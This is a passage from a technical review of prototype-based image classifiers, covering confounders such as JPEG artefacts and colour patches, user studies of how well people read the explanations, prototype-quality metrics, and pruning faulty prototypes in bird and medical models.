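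| Backbone | Training | Photographs in which a match moved (%) | Accuracy on normal photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 99.5 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 34.0 | 56.3 |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 93.0 | 79.6 |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 27.0 | 58.8 |

Adversarial training makes the attack much less successful but lowers accuracy by about 20 points, which few users would accept. The loss may depend on the task. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training improved bird sound classifiers on data unlike their training data. In AudioProtoPNet, a prototype network for bird sounds, the better of two versions of adversarial training also raised a combined measure of correct classification and stable latent patches from 0.27 to 0.65 under a fairly strong attack.

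Hoffmann and colleagues' result may matter less to someone inspecting her own network, which nobody is attacking. It proves that unlike patches can get high similarity scores, but it is little evidence of how often they do in ordinary photographs. Hoffmann and colleagues concede that carefully chosen noise is a known weakness of neural networks and that their result is not very surprising. Designers of newer networks often report a milder test called stability, which checks whether a prototype stays on the same body part when the picture changes slightly. Carretero and colleagues, for example, added random noise. Random noise isn't aimed at any prototype, so a network could pass this test and still fail the stomach test.

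### A confounder that no patch can show

The opposite failure, a low score for patches that look the same, can happen without an attacker. JPEG, the common format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint blocks and smudges called artefacts. Hoffmann and colleagues randomly picked 100 of the 200 CUB species, compressed all their pictures to a JPEG quality of 20%, left the other species' pictures unchanged, and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture. A dataset could end up with a similar difference in compression by accident if pictures of different classes came from different sources.

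They then compared test photographs of the compressed species with and without the compression. A person can barely tell the two versions apart, but the prototype that best matched the compressed version got a much lower score in the original. The highest-scoring prototypes also generally differed between the two versions, so the network's explanations would differ for two pictures that look almost the same.

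Accuracy also fell with a ResNet-18 backbone, from 80.2% when Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the test pictures of the same 100 species as in training to 44.8% when they compressed none. The pictures of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole drop came from the species whose pictures were compressed in training. If the network was equally accurate on both groups in the first test, its accuracy on those species dropped from about 80% to about 9%.

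The artefacts are a confounder, like the white plate under the edible mushrooms, but they cover the whole picture, so even a perfect heat map could not single them out. The prototype's own picture contains them too, but they just make it look like a slightly poor photograph of a bird's head. A person reviewing the prototypes would see heads and wings and approve them all. The explanation is unfaithful, not just hard to read, because it leaves out something that the score depended on heavily.

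Hoffmann and colleagues retrained the networks with a 50% chance of compressing each training picture, whatever its species. Deleting prototypes would not help much, since any prototype of a compressed species may depend on the artefacts. After retraining, the ResNet-18 network correctly classified 76.3% of the original test pictures, and 74.7% when the pictures of half the species were compressed. The similarity scores also became much steadier, though not completely steady. This remedy works only if someone already suspects compression. Hoffmann and colleagues expect similar trouble from the characteristic noise of ultrasound and MRI scanners, which a person checking prototypes would be just as likely to overlook. A simple precaution is to alter test pictures in ways that should not matter, such as saving them again at a different quality, and check whether the scores change.

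### What a convincing match is worth

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) showed that a prototype network can classify birds with about 85% accuracy while displaying pieces of cars as its prototypes. They warn that people tend to see a resemblance once an explanation suggests one, and can mistake the resemblance for evidence that the network is sound.

A bird watcher would notice a headlight among the pictures explaining why a network chose "least auklet", but would see nothing wrong if the display showed the wrong feature of the right bird. A network can therefore be highly accurate and display sensible-looking pictures that don't show the features it used.

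Hoffmann and colleagues' argument also concerns the reasons behind similarity judgments, but their condition only requires the judgments to match. A network and a person might agree on every pair of patches in a dataset while relying on different features, just as a network that detects plates agrees with a mushroom expert until someone moves the mushrooms. The difference matters only when one feature appears without the other, which is when a confounder causes errors. It is safer to treat a displayed prototype as a guess about what the network matched, and to test the guess by changing the feature in question. Displaying several patches per prototype narrows the guess, but the patches may still have more than one feature in common.

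### Testing colour, shape and texture separately

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) automated such a test in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*. Their method weakens or changes one visual characteristic of a photograph at a time and records how far a prototype's similarity score falls.

| Characteristic | How the method changes the photograph |
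|---|---|
| Hue | Shifts all colours, so that a blue bird turns purple |
| Saturation | Blends the photograph with a grey version of itself |
| Contrast | Blends every pixel with the photograph's average grey |
| Shape | Displaces the pixels along a wave, horizontally and vertically |
| Texture | Smooths away fine detail with a noise-removal filter |

A drastic change of colour would lower the score more than a slight change of shape, even if shape mattered more to the prototype. Nauta and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of the five types of change until each altered the backbone's output by the same amount on average. They also kept the changes small, because a network can behave erratically on pictures unlike those it was trained on.

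The importance of a characteristic for one photograph is

local importance = similarity score before the change − similarity score after the change

with both scores taken at the same place in the picture. Suppose a prototype scores 4.0 on a photograph, 2.5 after the change of hue and 3.8 after the change of texture. Hue then has an importance of 1.5 and texture 0.2, so the match depended mostly on colour.

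To describe a prototype in general, the method averages over the training photographs and gives more weight to those that match it well:

global importance = Σ (local importance × score before the change) / Σ (score before the change)

The average is weighted because many photographs don't contain the feature. Suppose a second photograph scores 0.5 both before and after the change of hue. A plain average of the two local importances would be 0.75, which makes colour seem half as important as it was in the matching photograph. The weighted average is 1.5 × 4.0 / 4.5, or 1.33.

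Nauta and colleagues applied this to the 2,000 prototypes of a ProtoPNet that classified 78.3% of the CUB test photographs correctly. Hue, shape and texture mattered a lot to some prototypes and hardly at all to others, while saturation and contrast had only a moderate influence throughout. Most of the results agreed with what a person would guess from the picture, but some did not. For one prototype, which shows a pair of red webbed feet, hue was by far the most important characteristic and shape counted for little, though a person might expect it to respond to webbed feet in general. The photographs of other species that matched it best showed red feet that were not webbed. Another prototype seems to show a red eye, but hue had little importance, and it matched well with black-eyed birds that had the same dark and light stripes around the eye.

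The method can also distinguish prototypes that look alike. Four prototypes of the white pelican are hard to tell apart, but one depends mainly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture. Among the 9,000 pairs of prototypes from the same species, Nauta and colleagues found 63 identical pairs and another 93 that were very close in the latent space. Most of the close pairs had similar importance scores, so they are probably redundant, but in a few pairs the scores differed enough for the prototypes to complement each other. Anyone removing duplicates could use the scores to decide which prototypes to keep.

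Because these scores concern faithfulness, Nauta and colleagues did not ask users to confirm them. There is also no list of correct answers to compare them with, so they checked whether the global scores were about the same on training and test photographs. They concluded that there was no significant difference, but the p-values they report are tiny, and in Welch's t-test, which they used, a tiny p-value is evidence that the averages do differ. Even finding no difference would have shown only that the scores are repeatable. The feet and eye examples are better evidence, because there the scores led to a prediction about which other birds would match, and the photographs confirmed it.

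The five changes also partly overlap. Smoothing the texture, for example, blurs edges, which affects shape. Each change also applies to the whole photograph, so where a latent patch depends on a large area, a high score for hue might reflect the colour of the background. However, further changes are easy to add. With JPEG compression as a sixth, the method could have detected the confounder that no patch could show.

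### HIVE: can people use the explanations?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on people who had to use them to make decisions. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Besides ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, they included two methods that produce heat maps: GradCAM, which explains an ordinary classifier's decisions afterwards, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image.

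In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds. The table gives the results on CUB. The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly, where random guessing would give 25%.

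| Method | Correct predictions that participants accepted (%) | Wrong predictions that participants accepted (%) | Correct choice out of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, though they accepted the fewest with ProtoPNet. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since an explanation makes a prediction seem right whether or not it is. But when participants had to choose between four explanations, they did worse with both prototype networks than with GradCAM's simple heat maps.

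The figures measure how well people can use the explanations to catch errors. They don't show that the explanations were unfaithful. When a network confuses two sparrows, an accurate explanation of its mistake may still look convincing because the birds look alike.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each matched region was to its prototype, which directly tests Hoffmann and colleagues' condition. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, which is practically zero. For ProtoPNet, they found no significant correlation in either task. However, p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 for correlations of the reported size correspond to only about ten data points, and a test that small could easily miss a real relationship.

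ProtoTree's low scores seem to come from difficulty in judging whether a prototype was present in the picture, rather than from confusion about decision trees. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly. But when they had to find the first step they disagreed with in ProtoTree's explanations, they judged only 52.8% of its predictions correctly, which is close to chance.

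Even so, participants liked having explanations. On average, they would give up explanations only for a classifier that was 6.2 points more accurate in a low-risk setting such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points in a high-risk one such as driving. They also rated their own understanding slightly lower after seeing how they had done.

### Objections to HIVE, and a larger comparison

Davoodi and colleagues raised several objections to HIVE's design. It covers only two prototype networks and one dataset of prototypes. Participants rate vague qualities on a scale, and they may understand those qualities differently. It measures the quality of prototypes by whether participants find the right species, although nothing suggests that they could tell 200 species apart. It marks regions with ProtoPNet's rectangles, which often include far more than the area that matched. It also sorts the prototypes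 by class and hides their similarity scores, although the network compares an image with all its prototypes at once and adds up the scores.

The last objection is most serious for the distinction task, because participants had to guess the outcome of a sum without seeing the numbers. Kim and colleagues had removed the numbers because people in trial runs found the full explanations too complicated. The objection doesn't affect the similarity ratings, which people should make without seeing the network's scores. Kim and colleagues also point out that 50 people per study is a small sample, and that an ideal test would involve experts doing real work.

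For their own study, Davoodi and colleagues trained six prototype networks on birds, cars and the seven groups of animals. They outlined the area with more than 70% activation instead of drawing a rectangle. Participants, again from Mechanical Turk, needed a perfect score on a qualifying test. One in five questions in the main tasks had a known answer, to catch people who were guessing.

In the first task, participants compared two prototypes from different networks and chose the one with the better patch, or both, or neither. A good patch was one that would make sense as a reason for calling the picture a bird, car or lion. In the second, they compared two pairs, each made up of a prototype and the region it had matched, and chose the pair in which the prototype and region showed the same thing, or both pairs, or neither. In the third, they saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes for a photograph,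 each with its relative score and a number standing for its class, and guessed which class the network had chosen. The three tasks covered 1,304 pairs of prototypes, 1,984 pairs of matches and 607 sets of ten. SPARROW and Deformable ProtoPNet are both variants of ProtoPNet.

| Network | Prototypes that participants chose as good (%) | Matches that participants chose as alike (%) | Network's decision guessed correctly (%) |
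|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

People found nearly all of TesNet's prototypes sensible but fewer than half of its matches. A gallery of prototypes, which is what someone debugging a network usually looks at first, can therefore look excellent even when the network matches those prototypes to things that don't resemble them. Some of the mismatches could be faithfulness problems caused by errors in the outlines, which come from enlarged activation maps. The task can't separate these from mismatches caused by the network's idea of similarity.

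Participants could often get the answer by adding up the relative scores for each class number, without looking at the pictures. The high figures in the last column therefore show that people can follow a weighted sum, but not that they understood the matches. Participants did badly with ProtoPool, whose classes share prototypes, so that each prototype came with three class numbers.

Before the third task, Davoodi and colleagues checked whether ten prototypes were enough to account for a decision. They kept only the highest-scoring prototypes for each bird photograph and recorded how often the network's answer stayed the same. ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet kept most of their decisions with ten prototypes. ProtoPool kept only 12% with ten, and 39% with 100 of its 202. This is the part of the study that tests faithfulness, meaning whether the displayed prototypes drove the decision. Participants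 saw only photographs that had passed this check, so the last column covers only the networks' most favorable cases.

People's judgments of prototypes also depend on the question they are asked. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) reports a study in which 15 users correctly guessed the class from ProtoPNet's prototypes 98% of the time and from ProtoTree's 55% of the time. But they rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes, and 20% of ProtoTree's, as fully useful for identifying the class. By contrast, Davoodi and colleagues' participants chose 89.6% of ProtoTree's prototypes as good.

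### Predicting the match

A stricter test of readability is to have people predict what the network will match, which they can't do by adding up scores or by finding an explanation agreeable. *DisParQ* (2026), which introduces a method for learning part concepts without labels, ran such a test with 120 participants. They saw the pictures that illustrate one prototype, then a new image with four marked regions, and chose the region that the network had matched, or none of them. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high with DisParQ as with PIP-Net.

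Tomczyk and colleagues asked 33 people to predict the decisions of several networks from the networks' explanations. People did best with the network that encodes each part of a bird separately. Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that faithful explanations make a network's decisions easier to predict. That is plausible, but this was a pilot study, and the networks differed in more than faithfulness.

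Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people; Tomczyk and colleagues cite an estimate of less than 1%. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) used two automatic measures of visual similarity instead, on the grounds that human judgements were not feasible. By these measures, its prototypes resembled the matched pictures 17% more closely on average than those of the best earlier network. But automatic measures may be a poor guide to how people use explanations. Kim and colleagues found almost no relationship between their participants' answers and three measures of how well GradCAM's heat maps locate the object. They also report that one of their studies, with 50 participants, cost only $70.

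### When the viewer is a clinician

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) adapted ProtoPNet to estimate a fetus's age from an ultrasound image of its head. They asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age from 65 images, first on their own, then with the network's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and its prototypes.

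The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the network's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the prototypes. The second improvement was not statistically significant, and practice might explain it, because the prototypes always came last. The network's own average error was 9.4 days. Six clinicians did better with the prototypes, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6. None of the factors Nicolson and colleagues asked about beforehand, such as years of experience, predicted who would benefit. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head rather than by eye, so a more familiar task might give a different result.

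Several clinicians could not understand the matches. One wrote that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image", and that the network sometimes used an area with too many artefacts for the naked eye to analyse, though perhaps not for the algorithm. A prototype of that area might depend on a confounder, or on a real sign of age that people have never learned to see. The clinicians' comments are not enough to tell which, so deleting the prototype because it looks meaningless might make the network worse.

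## Finding the faulty prototypes

To decide whether to keep a prototype, a reviewer usually needs to see its own picture, what else it matches, and how much it affects the model's predictions.

### Inspecting one prototype

Four things are worth looking at:

1. The source patch, the piece of a training photograph that projection assigned to the prototype. It should show something that belongs to the class.
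2. The ten or so training images that activate the prototype most, and a few from further down the ranking. They should match in the same place on the object as the source patch.
3. The weight in the last layer, including its sign. Multiplying it by a typical similarity score gives the points that the prototype adds to the class.
4. The best matches in other classes. Whatever these share with the source patch is often the feature that the network responds to.

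The reviewer accepts a prototype if everything fits and rejects it if it responds to something that should not count as evidence. If the prototype is partly right, for instance because it matches a head in some images and a branch in others, the reviewer marks it for correction.

A prototype's source patch can look right even when the prototype matches the wrong parts of other images. In one example from *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, a ProtoPNet prototype shows the neck of a rusty blackbird, but in the closest test photographs the strongest match moves between the eyes, the beak and the neck. Matches across classes can also reveal faults. When the researchers rotated a photograph of a western grebe by 25 degrees, one of the three prototypes that matched it best was a background prototype of another species.

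Enlarged heat maps can show a match in the wrong place, so doubtful cases need a finer map or a deletion test before anyone rejects them. Inspecting ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes takes about 17 hours at half a minute each, so it helps to rank them with automatic scores and inspect the most suspicious first.

### What counts as a fault

A confounder is the most serious fault. Elhadri and colleagues show a PIP-Net that learned to distinguish benign from malignant skin lesions partly by coloured patches, which appeared only in the pictures of benign lesions. The network could classify a malignant lesion as benign if it was photographed next to such a patch.

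An inconsistent prototype matches different parts in different images. One ProtoPNet prototype showed the skis of a snowmobile but also matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles. Such a prototype has no clear meaning but may still help the network classify images, so it usually needs to be corrected rather than rejected.

A duplicate repeats another prototype of the same class. Five of the ten western grebe prototypes in the same study showed the neck. In *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) started with 15 prototypes for IAIA-BL, a breast tumour classifier, and had 11 left after removing duplicates. Duplicates need to be judged together, because rejecting one copy of a confounder leaves the other in the model.

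Some prototypes hardly affect any decision. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, trained PIP-Nets with 2,048 channels on CUB, and on average only 858 channels ended up with a weight above zero, so the rest had no effect. In other networks the weight alone can be misleading, because a prototype with a large weight that scores about the same on every image only adds a roughly constant amount to its class score. A direct test is to set the weight to zero and count how many predictions change. If none do, the prototype can be checked last.

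### When the background is evidence

A patch of sea behind a gull is a fault only if the link between gulls and the sea won't hold in the pictures the network will be used on. Gulls live by the sea, and a birdwatcher who sees a bird on open water can rule out most woodland species before looking at its beak. The link will probably hold in photographs from the wild, but not in photographs from a rescue centre.

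Medical images raise the same question. Barnett and colleagues restricted IAIA-BL to the margin of a tumour, and it predicted malignancy about as well as a VGG-16 that could use the whole image. IAIA-BL scored 0.84 and the VGG-16 scored 0.87, with overlapping confidence intervals, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Barnett and colleagues suspect that the VGG-16 used information such as the patient's age, which it could have inferred from the density of the healthy tissue. Age does help predict cancer risk, but a doctor who already knows the patient's age might count it twice. A prototype of healthy tissue could therefore be useful in an automatic screening tool but harmful in a tool that advises doctors.

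Some activation outside the object is harmless for a simpler reason. Lin measures

background share = activation outside the bird's outline / total activation

and penalizes a prototype only when this share exceeds a set tolerance. Accuracy was 80.8% with a tolerance of 1% and 82.0% with a tolerance of 25%. Lin's explanation is that a strict limit excludes useful features at the edge of the bird. The result therefore supports some leniency about outlines, but says little about habitat.

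Background prototypes can also carry no information. In a test with computer-generated shapes, all of a ProtoPNet's prototypes for one of three classes showed the background, yet accuracy stayed high, presumably because the network could recognize that class by the absence of the other classes' shapes. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a background prototype is useful. A better check is to collect test images with different backgrounds and see whether accuracy stays high.

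### Activation precision

Barnett and colleagues designed activation precision to measure how much of a prototype's response falls where it should. They take the 5% of pixels with the highest values in the enlarged activation map and compute

activation precision = highlighted pixels inside the relevant region / all highlighted pixels

If 2,000 of 2,500 highlighted pixels fall on the bird, the activation precision is 0.8. The formula does not measure how much of the relevant region the prototype covers, because a good prototype may respond to a detail in only one part of that region.

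The result depends heavily on which region counts as relevant. When Barnett and colleagues counted the whole tumour, IAIA-BL scored 0.94 and ProtoPNet 0.51. When they counted only the parts of the margin a radiologist marked as relevant, the scores fell to 0.41 and 0.24. IAIA-BL had an advantage in both comparisons because its training penalized activation outside the marked regions.

Any error in the heat map carries over into activation precision. Because the metric's threshold is relative, it also scores images that the prototype does not match at all. It does not show whether a prototype on the right object responds to the right feature.

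### Consistency and stability

Huang and colleagues use CUB's part positions to check whether a prototype keeps to one part of the bird. They draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the peak of the prototype's activation map and list the parts whose marked points lie inside it. They do this for every test photograph of the prototype's class. Then

consistency = share of prototypes for which some part lies inside the box in at least 80% of the photographs

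For stability, they add random noise to each photograph and draw the box again:

stability = share of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts as before, averaged over all prototypes

Suppose a species has ten test photographs and three prototypes. Prototype A's box contains the crown in nine photographs. Prototype B's box contains a wing in four, the belly in three and a leg in three. Prototype C is a copy of A. Only A and C pass the 80% threshold, so consistency is 67%. If noise leaves the list of parts unchanged in nine photographs each for A and C and in six for B, stability is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 3, or 80%.

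The copy improved both scores, so neither measure penalizes duplicates. The box is also fairly large, at a tenth of a standard photograph, and many of the marked points lie close together on a bird's head, so a prototype could move between the beak and the eye and still count as consistent. The measure can also be too strict. CUB marks left and right wings separately, so a prototype that always matches the visible wing can fail if the birds face different ways.

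A related measure, purity, avoids some of this. *DisParQ* uses a version that treats left and right as the same part and excludes photographs in which the part is hidden. But purity covers only the images that activate a prototype most, so it can miss weaker matches, where the prototype tends to match other parts.

A prototype can get a perfect stability score without matching any marked part. If its box contains none before or after the noise, the two lists are equal, as happens when a prototype stays on the same patch of sky. This may help explain why, in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, Deformable ProtoPNet with a DINOv2 backbone and three prototypes per class had a stability of 80% but a consistency of less than 1%.

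### Distinctiveness and comprehensiveness

Zhu and colleagues look at all the prototypes of a class together. For distinctiveness, they draw a box of fixed size around each prototype's peak and measure the overlap of every pair of boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover:

distinctiveness = 1 − average overlap over all pairs of boxes and all test photographs

In the example with three prototypes, A and C overlap completely and B overlaps with neither. The average overlap across the three pairs is (1 + 0 + 0) / 3, so distinctiveness is 67%. A duplicate is easier to miss when there are more prototypes, because one identical pair among five otherwise separate prototypes still gives 90%, and one among ten gives 98%. Listing the pairs with the highest overlap is a better way to find duplicates than relying on the average. But overlap alone doesn't prove duplication,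 because two prototypes can match the same head for different reasons, such as its colour and its shape.

Prototypes scattered over the background would also be distinct. Zhu and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness to catch this. They scale each activation map to run from 0 to 1, keep the area above a threshold, and combine these areas for all prototypes of the class:

comprehensiveness = area that is both highlighted and on the object / area that is highlighted, on the object, or both

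If a bird covers 20,000 pixels and the prototypes together highlight 5,000, of which 4,500 are on the bird, the score is 4,500 / 20,500, or 22%. Highlighting sky lowers the score, but so does leaving most of the bird unhighlighted, which is a questionable penalty when species differ in a single field mark. A network could also score high with one prototype that highlights the whole bird, which would tell a person very little.

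### How common the faults are

Huang and colleagues trained six prototype networks on CUB with five backbones. The table shows each network's lowest and highest scores. The last row shows their own modified ProtoPNet.

| Network | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
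| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

At ProtoPNet's lowest score, about 1,700 of its 2,000 prototypes fail the consistency test. Even in the best network in the table, more than a quarter fail. The scores of ProtoTree and ProtoPool are harder to interpret because the formula assumes each prototype belongs to one class, and theirs do not.

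More accurate networks generally had more consistent prototypes, and ProtoPNet was more accurate on species whose prototypes were consistent. But accuracy can't replace inspection, since Zhu and colleagues' ProtoPNet was accurate but had inconsistent prototypes.

Newer designs still have the problem. OPAL, from 2026, has a consistency of 50.5% and a stability of 75.9%, the second-best scores in Carretero and colleagues' comparison. LucidPPN, the most consistent network there, may lead partly because it was trained with outlines of the bird's parts, which makes a test based on parts less independent.

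Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets: CUB, Stanford Cars, NICO (ten kinds of animals, with different backgrounds in training and testing) and AWA2 (fifty kinds of animals, where the network predicts visible attributes such as stripes). They used the same ResNet-50 backbone throughout and averaged four runs. The table gives accuracy and the number of active prototypes per image, which are those that score more than a tenth of the best match's score.

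| Dataset | ProtoPNet: accuracy (%) | ProtoPNet: active | ProtoPool: accuracy (%) | ProtoPool: active | PIP-Net: accuracy (%) | PIP-Net: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 70.2 | 1,348 | 67.3 | 168 | 74.0 | 68 |
| Cars | 82.6 | 1,198 | 83.3 | 170 | 85.8 | 69 |
| NICO | 90.0 | 16 | 89.9 | 3 | 91.4 | 71 |
| AWA2 | 43.9 | 184 | 46.3 | 88 | 62.4 | 70 |

A ProtoPNet decision is less complicated than the count of 1,348 prototypes suggests, because most of them have a weight near zero for the predicted class.

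To assess prototype quality, Schlinge and colleagues examined the five strongest matches in each image. ProtoPNet's tended to lie close together, which suggests duplicates, while PIP-Net's were almost always in separate places. On CUB, however, ProtoPNet's prototypes overlapped the background least and ProtoPool's most. Schlinge and colleagues note that many species share the same backgrounds, so shared prototypes can easily represent background. Chen and colleagues' automatic rule for removing background prototypes deleted about 108 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 but barely changed their overlap with the background.

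Schlinge and colleagues also report low consistency for all three networks, but their formula averages over the parts instead of taking the most frequent one, as Huang and colleagues' does. With averaging, a prototype that always matched a single part could get a low score. Their networks were also 5 to 10 points less accurate on birds and cars than the original versions, partly because the team used the same settings for all three, so more careful training might produce fewer faults.

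### Who can judge

Almost anyone can see that a patch shows sky instead of a bird, but deciding whether a pale eyebrow distinguishes two sparrow species requires knowledge of birds. The user study in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes* avoided this difficulty by using everyday objects such as pianos and toasters. However, when the researchers asked a yes-or-no question about whether a prototype was redundant, participants often answered no because it was meaningless, not because it was unique. An inspection form should therefore include a "can't tell" option.

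Judging prototypes from scans requires specialists, who do not always agree. Barnett and colleagues cite three studies in which physicians classified the features of breast tumours. Agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The higher agreement between IAIA-BL and its own radiologist, 0.74, is less impressive because the network had learned from that radiologist's labels. These figures concern tumours rather than prototypes, but they are a reason to ask at least two specialists and to treat any disagreement as unresolved. Elhadri and colleagues note that researchers rarely consult experts because of the cost.

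Automatic scoring takes little work when the parts are already labeled, but few datasets have such labels. Schlinge and colleagues could measure background overlap and consistency only on CUB, because their other three datasets lacked the necessary outlines and part positions.

Part labels can't identify every confounder either. Suppose all the photographs of one species come from a ringing station, where each bird wears a metal ring. A prototype of the ring would always match the leg, so it could score well on activation precision, consistency and stability. A person would spot the ring at once, but would have to check the prototypes again after every retraining, because training runs on the same data can produce different ones.

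## Deleting prototypes without retraining the network

The quickest way to delete a prototype is to set its weights in the last layer to zero. The prototype layer still computes its similarity score, but the score no longer affects the prediction. The backbone doesn't change, so the other prototypes keep their images and scores, and a reviewer who has already approved them doesn't need to check them again.

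Deleting a prototype lowers its class's score on every image that the prototype matched. Training fitted the last layer's weights jointly, with that prototype included, so the remaining weights don't compensate for its loss. One can accept the lower scores or refit the remaining weights.

### Setting the weights to zero

A ProtoPNet prototype for birds has 200 weights, one for each species. The 199 that connect it to other species are usually close to zero after training but may not be exactly zero, so deleting the prototype completely means setting all 200 to zero. In the goldfinch example, deleting the best wing prototype would take 5.26 points off the class's score of 33.2, while the other species' scores would barely change. Deletion therefore puts the repaired class at a disadvantage, and whether a goldfinch keeps its label depends on how far behind the runner-up was.

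Deleting prototypes can reduce accuracy only slightly when a network has more of them than it needs. In *But that's not why*, Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022) zeroed about 200 background prototypes in a ProtoPNet that classifies birds. Accuracy fell from 77.8% to 77.0%, then rose to 77.6% after they refitted the last layer.

Someone still has to choose which prototypes to delete. Chen and colleagues proposed an automatic rule that removes a prototype if its nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, because such prototypes usually show background. It will miss the worst confounders. If every picture of one seabird carries a blue square, the patches nearest to a blue-square prototype all come from that seabird, so the rule keeps the prototype.

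### Switching off prototypes in a medical PIP-Net

In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) zeroed the prototypes for coloured patches in skin lesion images, without refitting. The patches are colour calibration charts that appear only beside benign lesions, and half of the benign lesions in the public collection they used have one.

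They counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of the places where it appeared overlapped a coloured patch, using patch outlines drawn by other researchers. This gave 43 prototypes. Setting their weights to zero reduced the number of prototypes in use from 113 to 75, presumably because a few of the 43 already had no weight. To measure how much the network had depended on the patches, they also tested it on images of malignant lesions with a patch pasted in.

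| Test images | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Malignant | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 9.1 | 65.7 |

Before the deletion, pasting a patch onto images of correctly classified cancers made the network label most of them benign, but afterwards the patch made little difference. The network also still classified almost all of the benign lesions with patches correctly, although the average number of relevant prototypes in these images fell from 13.6 to 2.6.

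Overall accuracy fell slightly, but that figure alone is a misleading measure of the edit. The loss was mainly on benign lesions without a patch, where accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 93.8%. Some of the deleted prototypes probably matched ordinary skin as well, since a 20% overlap was enough for deletion. The same deletions raised accuracy on malignant lesions, because PIP-Net has no negative weights and fewer prototypes could now add to the benign score.

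After the repair, the network still recognized fewer malignant lesions with a patch pasted into the picture (65.7%) than without one (69.3%), a difference of about 13 pictures out of 361. A surviving prototype may still respond to the patches, or the pasted patch may sometimes hide part of the lesion.

Deleting prototypes worked less well in a second case, from a Dutch hospital. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards a hip fracture, 20 appeared only in one X-ray view, which staff take in the emergency room when a patient can't move. Some of these images show the edge of the bed. Patients who can't move often have a broken hip, so the view predicts the label. When Nauta and colleagues switched off the 20 prototypes, about half of the images with that view scored zero for both classes, because the network had found no other evidence for either class in them.

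When the score is zero, the user at least knows that the network has no answer, and a doctor may well prefer that to a confident "fracture" based on the bed. But a network that abstains on half of its emergency patients is not much use to that doctor. Zeroing can remove a bad reason for a prediction, and it worked for the skin lesions because the network already had good reasons to rely on.

### Refitting the last layer

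After a deletion, the remaining weights are no longer the best fit for the remaining prototypes. Refitting the weights takes fairly little compute, because it repeats only the last stage of ProtoPNet's training, and the similarity scores of the training images can be computed once and reused.

There are two ways to keep deleted prototypes out when refitting the weights. A penalised refit starts their weights at zero and adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the size of those weights, but still lets them change. A strict refit removes the prototypes from the calculation, so their weights cannot change.

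The choice of training images matters at least as much. In the traffic-sign network with the yellow squares, a refit restored most of the accuracy on signs with a square, but only by using other prototypes that also contained the square. If every training image of a class contains the confounder, a refit is likely to rely on it again.

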